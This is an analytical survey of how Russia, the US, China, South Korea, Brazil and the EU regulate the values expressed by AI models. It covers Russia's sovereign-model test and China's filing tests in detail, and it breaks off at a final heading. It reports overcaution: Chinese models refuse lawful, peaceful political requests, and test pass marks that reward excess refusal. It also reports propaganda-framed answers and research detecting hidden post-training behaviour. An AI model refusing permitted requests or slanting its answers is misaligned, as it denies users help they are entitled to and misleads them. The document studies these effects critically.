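President Vladimir Putin signed Law No. 243-FZ, on supporting the development of AI technologies, on 26 July 2026, and most of it took effect on 1 September. It deals with large foundation models. According to Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, a program qualifies only if it performs intellectual tasks about as well as people do, learns from data, serves as a basis for other software, handles a wide range of tasks and contains at least one billion parameters. Their examples include GigaChat from the state-controlled bank Sber, YandexGPT, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The law firm Denuo notes in *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the law does not cover a shop's recommendation system.

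Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, call the parameter count a relatively crude threshold. The European Commission looks at the computing used in training instead, and treats 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with one billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text needs

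6 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²¹

operations, about a seventeenth of the European figure. Russia's law can therefore cover models small enough to run on a laptop.

It also covers models that foreign companies offer to users in Russia, but with few requirements. Anyone who provides such a model must tell users who owns the rights to its output and give them the option of labelling AI-generated audio and video. These rules do not require foreign chatbots to express Russian values.

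### Sovereign and national models

The values are tied to two legal statuses, "sovereign" and "national", that Russian developers can apply for. The table combines the law's requirements with those in the draft rules that the Ministry of Digital Development published on 27 November 2026.

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal entity under Russian control | The same |
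| Components | The developer's own | May include foreign components under an open licence, even whole models |
| Control over development | Developer can reproduce the whole cycle, including training | Developer controls the essential characteristics and can freely retrain the model |
| User requests and data | In data centres in Russia that Russian legal entities own | The same |
| Computing power of each cluster used (draft) | At least 4 exaflops | At least 1 exaflop |
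| Russian law and traditional values | Positive finding from a test | The same |

Russian control means holding more than half of a company's votes, according to *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a memo by the law firm Firm.One on aebrus.ru. The state, a region, a municipality or a citizen without a second nationality can hold those votes, directly or through other companies. Denuo observes that this leaves room for joint ventures with foreign partners.

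An exaflop is a quintillion (10¹⁸) operations per second. A chip of the kind used to train the Swiss model Apertus performs roughly 10¹⁵ per second at the precision common in training, so the sovereign threshold corresponds to about 4,000 such chips, nearly as many as in the Swiss cluster. The national threshold, about 1,000 chips, is harder to justify, because Singapore's team adapted NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model with only 32 chips. Under the draft, a Russian university that did equally good work at that scale could not get national status for its model, whatever values the model's answers reflected.

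The two categories, sovereign and national, match the existing industry. A source told the news outlet RBC that Sber's model meets the sovereign criteria and Yandex's meets the national ones. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Sber trains GigaChat from scratch, using an architecture its engineers describe as modelled on DeepSeek's. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro with weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and the models of the other two leading developers, T-Bank and MTS, are also based on Qwen. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) concludes that Russia has almost no AI that deserves to be called sovereign. According to Церковный's *весной 2027 года в России зарегистрируют как минимум две суверенные модели ИИ* (2026), the minister, Maksut Shadaev, nevertheless expects to register at least two sovereign models in spring 2027.

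Ownership and location do little to make a model reflect Russian values. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese-made models answered value surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people, so a Russian company that starts from the Chinese model Qwen may end up with a model that also leans American. Training from scratch on web text could have a similar result. If the law is to make models reflect Russian values, it will have to rely almost entirely on the test.

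### What the status is worth

Only sovereign and national models qualify for state support under the law. The government can offer money, property, guarantees and information, and *Промпт перемен* (Белый, 2026) also mentions simpler paperwork and favourable terms for renting data centres. Developers can also ask for government datasets to train on, except personal data and legally protected secrets. They take part in drafting ethical rules for AI and proposals for state policy, so companies whose models qualify will help shape the rules for later applicants.

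The most valuable benefit may be an exception to copyright that applies only to the training of sovereign and national models. Denuo reads it as allowing a developer to copy protected works for training, probably without paying, if it obtained them lawfully or if they are openly accessible. But a laboratory can test a model only after its developer has trained it. Developers therefore have a strong reason to make sure their models pass, because a model that fails does not qualify as sovereign or national, and it is unclear whether the exception would still protect a developer that may have copied millions of works to train it.

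From 1 March 2027, the government may also specify cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. The explanatory note mentions sensitive areas such as state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the list could grow. Shadaev wants such models to have priority in education, healthcare, public administration and critical infrastructure. "Priority" could mean either a preference in tenders or a closed market, which makes a big difference to a hospital that already uses another model.

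If an information system keeps its data in Russia and contains a model that was already in operation on 1 March 2027, the restriction doesn't apply to it until 1 September 2032. A clinic that installs an open Chinese model on its own servers this winter could probably keep it for five years.

The law doesn't ban foreign models, but when the government reserves a use for Russian-controlled suppliers, it effectively bans foreign suppliers from that use, even if they adapt their models to Russian culture. OpenAI's models could match every item on Russia's list of values, and the company would still be ineligible because Russians do not control it.

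### How the March draft shrank

The ministry's first draft was much more ambitious and tried to regulate AI in general. It was open for public consultation from 18 March to 15 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law*. Sovereign and national models would have had to be created entirely in Russia by Russian citizens and companies, with data from Russian sources, as www1.ru's *Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law on sovereign AI* (2026) reported. A further category of "trusted" models would have determined which models state bodies and critical facilities could use.

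By June the government had cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 and renamed it. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* reports that the revised bill dropped the trusted category, the requirement for Russian data and the requirement that all developers be Russian citizens. The new version also contained no power to ban foreign AI models.

Businesses had pushed for these changes, arguing that the first draft would raise costs, delay products and drive development abroad. They pointed out that no existing Russian model met the criteria, since all used foreign components and open datasets. Experts added that many working Russian services run on models such as DeepSeek. The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. Kuteynikov and Popovets say that different interest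 groups seemed to have written separate parts of the draft without coordinating.

The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, then held the first reading on 7 July and the second and third the next day. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI, requiring 'respect for traditional Russian values'* notes that the principle of respecting traditional Russian values had also drawn questions but stayed in the bill. A summary by the law firm KKMP lists it among the seven principles in the March draft.

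The requirement for Russian data would have forced every developer to start again, and companies could estimate what that would cost. Nobody could estimate the cost of the values requirement because it had no definite content yet. This may be why only the data requirement was dropped, though the political risk of arguing against traditional values in Russia is an equally good explanation.

### A list of values from 2022

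Russia at least has an official text to test alignment against. In November 2022 Putin approved *Основы государственной политики по сохранению и укреплению традиционных российских духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2022), a strategic document on national security. Paragraph 5 lists the traditional values, which include life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, service to the Fatherland, strong families, creative labour, the priority of the spiritual over the material, mercy, justice, collectivism, historical memory and the unity of Russia's peoples.

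A later paragraph already directs officials to assess projects against these values when deciding on state support. The AI law therefore extends an existing condition from films and youth programmes to software.

Many people in other countries would accept most of the values on the decree's list, but the values can conflict. Suppose a young man asks a chatbot how to apply for civilian service because his beliefs forbid him to carry a weapon. Russia's constitution gives him that right. The decree lists both human rights and service to the Fatherland as traditional values, and it warns against "destructive ideology" that fosters a negative attitude to military service. Explaining the procedure would be consistent with human rights, but a strict examiner might decide that it conflicts with what the decree says about military service.

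The decree is more specific about what it opposes. It describes marriage as a union of a man and a woman, names the United States among the threats to traditional values, and counts the promotion of "non-traditional sexual relations" as part of the destructive ideology. An examiner could write a test question more easily from these passages than from the word "mercy".

The list is not based on a survey of Russians. Yao and colleagues would compare a model with a community's actual judgments, whereas the Russian standard is a single text that the president approved. A model could score well against that text and still answer differently from most people in Kazan or Vladivostok. The decree gives Orthodoxy a special role and names Islam, Buddhism and Judaism as part of the country's heritage, but it leaves open how a model should answer when their teachings differ.

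### Who runs the test

The first plans, in August 2026, involved several accredited laboratories. The ministry was preparing the rules with the FSB, the domestic security service, and FSTEC, a technical security agency. The laboratories would give models control tasks and try to get around their safeguards.

CNews' *«Яндекс» создает тест для проверки ИИ на соответствие духовно-нравственным ценностям* (2026) reported that Yandex had presented the government with a concept for a national dataset of test tasks and model answers. Nobody had decided who would be responsible for the content, and the industry proposed a joint commission of officials, companies and experts. Yandex knows how to build such a dataset, but it is also likely to apply for a status, so it would be helping to write the test for its own models.

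The November draft gives the job to one body, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences. According to Коммерсантъ's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* (2026), a developer's application must describe the model's algorithms, components and training process, the computing infrastructure, and the results of the developer's own tests. The institute also gets access to the model's programming interface, with no limit on the number, length or content of its questions.

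Дождь's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) adds that the institute will compare answers with reference data and may use other AI models as judges. The federal budget pays for the examination. An AI judge's own post-training influences its ratings, as it did in Switzerland, where a Chinese model rated how well answers fitted a Swiss charter.

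The institute's finding is only the beginning. According to Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026), which draws on the ministry's press office, the steps are:

1. The institute checks the model against the law and the "cultural context".
2. The developer applies to the ministry, which checks the documents.
3. The security agencies give or withhold their agreement.
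4. A subcommission on AI makes a proposal, and the government commission on digital development decides.
5. The ministry enters the model in a register, which should be public.

A model needs a positive finding to get a status, but the security agencies and the commission could still block it. The final decision is political, which makes the ministry's description of the institute as an independent laboratory somewhat irrelevant.

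The draft allows developers to contest a finding they consider incorrect, and the ministry has included the expense in its cost estimate. Коммерсантъ names no separate body that would hear these complaints. This matters because a developer can't prove that a low mark for patriotism is wrong, as they could in a dispute over arithmetic, and so needs someone with the authority to overrule the examiner's idea of patriotism.

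The institute would update and publish the test tasks no more than once a year. Publication has the advantage of showing outsiders which questions the state considers important, but it also lets developers tune their models to the tasks. Unless the final rules also set a minimum frequency for updates, the institute could leave the same tasks in place for several years.

The ministry expects the rules to cost developers 498 million roubles over six years, about $6 million at the current exchange rate. It counts 1,490 potentially affected companies, so the average cost is about 334,000 roubles ($4,000) each. But these companies are the owners of Russian software with some AI in it, and very few of them could build a model with a billion parameters, let alone rent an exaflop of computing power. A serious applicant will spend far less on the paperwork than on chips.

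These are draft rules, open for public comment, and could still change before their planned start on 1 March 2027.

### The government's reasons and its critics

According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), the law's explanatory note gives practical reasons such as faster development, technological independence, safety and more efficient administration. Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister responsible, said the government wanted "to give Russian AI its own color" and to encourage its use in critical fields.

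According to Дождь, Putin said that a model trained on "alien values" imperceptibly suggests those values to other people, so Russia must control the behaviour of its own models. His claim about influence has some support, because many models lean towards American answers and users rarely see where an answer comes from. His conclusion about control follows less easily, because a Russian who wants to avoid foreign influence could compare several models with different leanings. A state test that pushes every approved model towards the same answers makes that harder.

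*Sovereign Intelligence*, from a Ukrainian organisation, argues that Russia is turning AI into an instrument of state ideology and propaganda. The source has an interest in the matter, as Russia is at war with Ukraine. But the decree supports part of the criticism, because it classes traditional values as a matter of national security and calls for a state information policy that strengthens them in the public mind. Whether the test becomes a tool of propaganda depends on whether its tasks cover subjects such as the reasons for the war, rather than harmless ones such as how to address a grandmother.

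Other critics doubt that anyone can run the test. In Псковская Лента Новостей's *Нейросеть, вы духовная? А историческую память уважаете?* (2026), a columnist from the Pskov region asks how many points a neural network should get for patriotism. Two reasonable examiners could give very different scores, though readers will at least be able to tell from the published tasks whether the examiners have a method.

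An expert quoted in BFM.ru's *Эксперт о новых правилах развития ИИ в РФ* (2026) fears that bureaucratic obstacles will slow the development of Russian models. Firm.One sees a danger for competition. Large models are expensive to build, so there will be few developers, and the state support and reserved markets that come with a government status could make some of them dominant. The competition authority might then investigate them for refusing rivals access to data or imposing unfair terms.

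### American contracts and "woke AI"

The United States has attached conditions about values to government purchases of AI in the name of neutrality. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order required federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

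One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. Most people would call that an error. The order goes further and classes a whole set of ideas about race and sex as a threat to reliable AI.

The rules leave vendors considerable freedom. A developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing, for example, the system prompt, specifications or test results. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the breach within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

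The Office of Management and Budget turned this into instructions for agencies in memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025. Contracts for language models had to include terms on the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Agencies had to obtain at least a model's acceptable use policy, a summary of its design and limits, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They could ask for more detail about training and testing when necessary, but were to avoid requiring access to the model's weights.

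In legal form, the order sets a conditional rule. A company that dislikes the principles can decline to sell to federal agencies, and the order expresses reluctance to regulate what AI models do in the private market.

It is less clear whether the order belongs with rules on cultural alignment, because it names no reference group. It doesn't require a model to know American customs or agree with American opinion, and a model from any country could in principle be neutral as the order defines it. If cultural alignment requires a reference group, the order concerns only value alignment.

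The order still belongs to the wider class of cultural alignment rules, even though it claims to be neutral. Americans disagree about whether it is biased to mention a past injustice when a user asks about differences in wealth between black and white families. Someone has to decide which answer is neutral, and the order settles part of that question by calling one side's ideas dogma, with no corresponding example from the other side. A later administration could keep the word "neutrality" and change the example, and vendors would then have to change what they treat as neutral.

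Russia and the United States therefore use similar means with different standards. Russia has an official list of values and a state examiner. The American rules have two broad principles and rely mainly on disclosure and user complaints. A vendor could satisfy an American agency with a special version or a revised system prompt and leave its public chatbot unchanged.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

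A state can also set conditions for funding without testing values. South Korea's science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 to develop national foundation models and supported them with chips, data and help hiring researchers. It planned to reduce the number of teams through repeated evaluations.

In the first evaluation, in January 2026, benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert assessment for 35 and user assessment for 25. Good Korean would help a team's scores from users and experts, but none of the three parts separately tested Korean values. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage passed.

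The decisive cultural question was where a model came from. The ministry eliminated Naver, the maker of HyperClovaX, because its entry used weights from Alibaba's Qwen to process images, which the ministry did not consider independent enough. Naver has worked on Korean-language AI for years, and nothing in the decision suggested that its model understood Korea worse than the winners' models did.

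South Korea was stricter about foreign weights than Russia is in granting national status, which a developer can get for a model built on the whole of Qwen. But a Korean team could lose its funding only over performance or independence, not over its model's advice, such as what a daughter should do about her parents. Korea may still get models that fit its culture, because the teams have Korean customers to please.

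### When a condition becomes a duty

BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) describes the Russian check as voluntary, with access to state support and public procurement as the reward. How voluntary it is depends on who is deciding. Let *R* be a developer's yearly revenue, *s* the share of it that comes from customers who may use only approved models, *B* the yearly value of subsidies and other benefits, and *C* the yearly cost of complying, including any customers who dislike the result. Complying pays if

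*s* · *R* + *B* > *C*

This alone does not make a condition a duty, because companies do many things only for the money. A condition becomes a duty in practice when the company could not survive without *s* · *R* + *B*, or when the state could punish a refusal in other ways.

By this test, Russia's leading developers have little choice even before the government reserves any uses. Kuteynikov and Popovets observe that Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and MTS all depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. A bank that declined to have its model examined for patriotism would have to consider how its other regulators might react. The check is voluntary in practice for a small Russian company that sells a chatbot to restaurants, though the computing thresholds put it mostly out of reach.

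The American order puts less pressure on a large developer with hundreds of millions of private users, which can do without federal contracts if necessary, than on a small firm that writes software only for federal agencies. A clause that the large developer can decline can be nearly mandatory for the small firm, so you can tell very little about a company's freedom to refuse from the word "voluntary" in a law or press release.

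The change affects buyers legally as well as economically. Once the Russian government reserves a use for approved models, hospitals and ministries in that field will have to use one. Applying for approval will remain voluntary for developers, but doctors will not be allowed to choose a model that failed. The list of reserved uses will therefore matter more than the wording of the statuses, and the government can extend that list without going back to parliament.

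These rules may also affect private users. Sber could keep separate versions of GigaChat for schools and home use, but training, testing and updating both would cost more. If it keeps only the approved version, a woman who asks at home whether to leave her husband will get advice from a model that had to pass the state's test, even though no rule covers her conversation.

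## Laws that prescribe the values of AI output

A Russian developer can decline the state's test of values and still sell its chatbot to restaurants. Chinese developers have less choice, because China's rules on values apply to every company that offers generative AI to the public. Most chatbots there also have to go through an official filing procedure that includes a test.

### What the Interim Measures require

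China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven central government bodies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The measures rank below a statute but bind companies. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

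Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", twelve values the Communist Party adopted in 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. The same clause prohibits content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Article 4 also calls for respect for "social mores, ethics, and morality", its closest reference to everyday custom.

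The April 2023 draft went further and required generated content itself to "embody" the core socialist values, according to Zhang's *China's New AI Regulations* (2023). No developer could guarantee that, since much ordinary content, such as a recipe, has nothing to do with those values. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* describes the final text as milder because companies must take effective measures towards these goals but need not meet them in every case. Article 5 only encourages "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content.

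The duty still has force, because providers are responsible for the output as if they had produced it themselves. If they discover illegal content, they have to stop generating it, correct the model, for instance by retraining, and report to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and what rules the people labelling it followed. Penalties come from existing laws or, where those set none, range from warnings to suspension of the service. Under one of those laws, the Cybersecurity Law, companies have faced fines of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) since January 2026, and the people responsible up to 1 million yuan, according to techieray. The authorities can also use technical measures, such as blocking, against foreign services that don't comply.

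### How the phrase becomes a test

In Abbott and Snidal's terms, Article 4 is high on obligation and delegation but low on precision about values, much like Vietnam's duty to comply with cultural values. China has since defined the values more precisely in technical documents.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any popular chatbot. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that companies have to file twice, once with the central CAC for the algorithm and once with a provincial office for the generative AI service.

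*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, explains what the assessment should contain. It lists 31 risks in five groups: eight violations of core socialist values, nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two kinds of poor answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

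The first group largely repeats the content prohibited in Article 4 and does not require a model to express any of the twelve values. Output violates core socialist values if it incites separatism or promotes pornography, but not if it fails to express dedication or friendship. TC260 thus turned a set of ideals into a list of things to avoid, which a company can check much more easily.

Companies check their models with banks of questions that they compile themselves, following TC260's rules on size and coverage.

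| What the company tests | Minimum size of the bank | Subjects | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | 2,000 questions | All 31 risks | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | 500 questions | The 17 risks concerning socialist values and discrimination | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers when it should | 500 questions | Includes China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs | Refuses at most 5% |

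The company samples at least 1,000 questions for the first test and 300 for each of the others. In samples of its training data, at least 96 percent of 4,000 items checked by hand and 98 percent of a larger set checked with software must be free of the listed risks. The company should update its question banks monthly and its library of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspicious keywords weekly. The tests can therefore cover a newly sensitive subject within weeks, without any change in the law.

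A model could meet the first pass mark while failing half of the questions on risks concerning socialist values. The bank of 2,000 questions should contain at least 50 on each of these eight risks, or at least 400 in total. If it contains 400, a sample of 1,000 with the same proportions would include 200 of them. The model may fail 100 questions overall, so it could pass even if all 100 failures were among these 200.

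The refusal test is much stricter, because a model may answer at most 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. Even a model with a long-run refusal rate of 95 percent would fail on about 43 percent of samples by chance. At a long-run rate of 97 percent, it would fail on about 2 percent. A careful developer therefore has reason to make its model refuse more often than the standard requires, including on borderline questions.

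The third test limits this caution and is the only one of the three that mentions Chinese culture and customs. But it measures only whether the model refuses to answer, so a model that describes the Dragon Boat Festival wrongly can still pass.

### A recommended standard that decides approvals

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) turned the technical document into a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and the rates of 90, 95 and 5 percent, but its requirements omit two provisions of the 2024 document. One barred companies from training models on information that China blocks, and the other directed them to screen users' messages to guide the model towards "positive" content.

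The new standard also looks softer in form. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued it as a recommended standard, as the T in GB/T indicates. The 90 percent rate is in the main text, but the refusal rates and the list of risks are in appendices marked "for reference". TC260 had labelled its own list of risks normative.

The standard is voluntary, but following it is the safest way for a company to complete the filing that the law requires. The standard's introduction says that it supports filing, testing and evaluation, and the authorities use it as a reference. A company could try to prove the safety of its model in some other way, but it would have to persuade those same authorities.

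The filing system has grown quickly. It covered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). By the end of February 2026 it covered 796, and another 481 applications or functions had completed a separate registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). Products already on the market must display their filing or registration number.

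How strictly officials check is less clear. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that China can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. But the CAC does intervene. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites the CAC's report on a 2025 campaign in which the company Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and others improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

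Companies also help write the rules. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek joined them for the 2025 standard. Their involvement probably makes the tests more practical and gives them an advantage over competitors that first see the rules when they are published.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

If the tests influence models, the effect should be strongest on Chinese politics. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 political requests in English, all for lawful, peaceful activities such as organising a petition or criticising a policy. Matched versions differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often models refused.

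| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American (two GPT models, Claude, Gemini) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

In one case, Kimi gave a user a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the request named Chinese cities, it declined and directed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the activity was the same.

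The Chinese models' refusal rates also varied with the type of activity. The models refused 32.6 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion and 59.7 percent of those that would help people organise. They refused 53.7 percent of requests to organise people even when the purpose was to support the government. This resembles earlier findings on Chinese social media, where censors targeted collective action more than criticism, and it fits the concern with "social mobilization" in Article 17.

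When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and other places shrank by 42 points, partly because the models gave more evasive or heavily qualified answers instead of refusing. Such answers made up 23 percent of responses in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting only refusals would therefore make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are.

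Pan and Xu asked models factual questions instead of requesting help. They put 145 questions on Chinese politics to four Chinese and five other models, in most cases 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 percent (ChatGLM) and 60 percent (Baichuan) of the time, and the others at most 2.8 percent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Most of these models date from 2023, so the individual rates are weak evidence about current products.

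Newer models still differ in how they handle claims critical of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with information operations, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests involving harmless claims but 18 percent of those involving claims critical of China. The drop was less than 10 percentage points for ten of the 19 models tested.

Some Chinese models answer sensitive questions with the government's view, which a count of refusals would not detect. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), reviewers read four models' Chinese-language answers to 32 such questions. They judged that Qwen used official propaganda framing in 94 percent of its answers and DeepSeek in 78 percent.

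### The law or the training data?

None of these studies proves that the Measures caused the differences. Chinese models might answer differently because they were trained on text that the state had already shaped.

The best evidence for this comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compared a large public collection of Chinese web text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.6 percent of the documents in the collection shared long passages with these articles, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of them by excluding official websites.

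They then trained an American model, Llama 2, on more Chinese text. After just 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Commercial American models also described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The Measures cannot explain this difference, because they don't govern how American companies train models for users outside China.

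But favourable answers are different from refusals, and several findings suggest that developers added the refusals later. Pan and Xu reasoned that if Chinese training text caused the refusals, models would refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The difference they found was much smaller than the gap between Chinese models and others. That gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions about Chinese politics. This argument isn't conclusive, because a Chinese developer may train a model on so much Chinese text that it affects the English answers too.

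*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the internal activity of the post-trained version on harmless prompts. The match carried over to other subjects but failed on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure produced no such failure with Llama 2. This is consistent with Qwen having acquired the sensitivity in post-training, though the result can't show that anyone intended it.

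Some restrictions may be in the service that hosts a model rather than in the model itself. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 questions on China-sensitive topics differently from a set of mostly Western models, while a version hosted by Amazon did not. Neither version stood out on American politics. Because the Measures apply to public services in China, a developer has a reason to put restrictions in its own service. Other differences between the two versions could also explain the result.

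Even if developers added the restrictions deliberately, they may have been following older laws or guessing what officials wanted. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused questions about political figures very often when asked in Russian, more than a year before Russia adopted its AI law. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the American models also refused requests about China more often than requests about other places, by 23 points. If the same causes affect Chinese models equally, they would account for about 23 points of the 62-point gap between China and foreign countries, leaving 39 to explain. This estimate is rough, but it shows why the whole gap should not be attributed to Chinese law.

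The law also affects AI output through the training data, because companies must filter the data and avoid sources with more than 5 percent illegal or "unhealthy" content. The distinction between the law and the training data as causes is therefore partly artificial. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* makes a similar point about a developer's region, which affects the data, the languages and the moderation rules together.

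The Measures probably contribute to the refusals, since the filing test rewards them, but nobody has measured how much. A better study would compare a company's model shortly before and after the company prepared it for filing. Pan and Xu make only a weak version of this comparison. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested that predates the Measures, refused least, but it also came from a more academic background than the others.

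### The government's reasons

According to Article 1, the Measures aim to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. Article 3 gives equal weight to development and security and provides for "tolerant and cautious" management. The 2025 standard states that generative AI has created many new risks and needs a safety baseline.

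Many of the rules would be uncontroversial elsewhere. They require developers to prevent discrimination, protect personal data and guard against addiction among minors. The 2024 document also warns of AI that could help people make biological weapons. techieray notes that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and that Chinese officials count threats to the social order among the risks of AI. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) calls the approach "controlled care", in which the state both protects consumers and keeps ideological control.

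The two parts need separate justifications. A parent benefits if a chatbot won't discuss suicide methods with a child, but it is harder to say which user benefits when a chatbot protects the nation's image. The government could reply that social stability benefits everyone, but Liu and colleagues point to a disadvantage for the government. Officials learn about corruption and failed policies from public criticism, and the Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests that expressed opposition without any attempt to organise people. Three of the four models could tell such criticism from mobilisation when asked to classify it, so they did not refuse because they failed to understand the difference.

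A survey comparison by Haslett and colleagues suggests that the rules also do little to make models' answers reflect the everyday values of Chinese people. A company can prepare a model thoroughly for questions on separatism without changing how it answers questions about divorce.

### Brazil's bill and cultural rights

Brazil's bill 2338/2023 treats culture as a matter of rights. According to techieray, Article 2 lists equality, non-discrimination, plurality, diversity and the protection of cultural rights as principles, and Article 3 adds equity, inclusion and accessibility for vulnerable groups. Techieray believes the bill would require high-risk AI systems to uphold these principles. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024, but it was still before the Chamber of Deputies in late 2025.

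Brazil's constitution guarantees cultural rights to everyone and specifically protects Indigenous and Afro-Brazilian culture. Because these rights belong to people who want to practise their culture, a principle based on them doesn't require officials to decide what Brazilian values are, whereas China's rules start from a single official list of values.

Suppose a school uses AI to mark essays, and the system gives low marks to pupils who write respectfully about Candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion. If the bill became law, their parents could argue that the system violated the principles of non-discrimination and cultural rights. They would have a weaker case against a chatbot that could provide little information about Candomblé, and might have none if the chatbot did not count as high-risk. Like Vietnam's cultural clause, the principles would need more detailed rules or court decisions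 before developers knew what to build.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Wa Nkongolo describes the EU's AI Act as a precautionary law based on fundamental rights. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk systems, for example in recruitment and education. It does not list European values that a chatbot must express, and its recital on cultural diversity creates no duty.

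One binding provision comes close to requiring cultural fit. Article 10(4) requires the data used to develop a high-risk system to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A company that trains recruitment software on German applications and sells it in Portugal would have to consider whether the software correctly interprets Portuguese qualifications and careers. Article 10 also requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, which might help applicants whom the software rejects for speaking in a way associated with an ethnic minority.

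These duties concern whether a system works properly and fairly in a particular place, not whether it shares local opinions. They apply only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary chatbot that gives marriage advice would not normally count as one. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Act is even weaker on language. Providers of high-risk systems must give authorities documents in an official EU language that the authorities can easily understand, but no provision requires a general chatbot to support Maltese or Basque, or to perform well in them. Developers of general-purpose models have duties concerning documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, serious risks. The Act leaves inclusive and diverse design to voluntary codes of conduct.

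### Three kinds of duty

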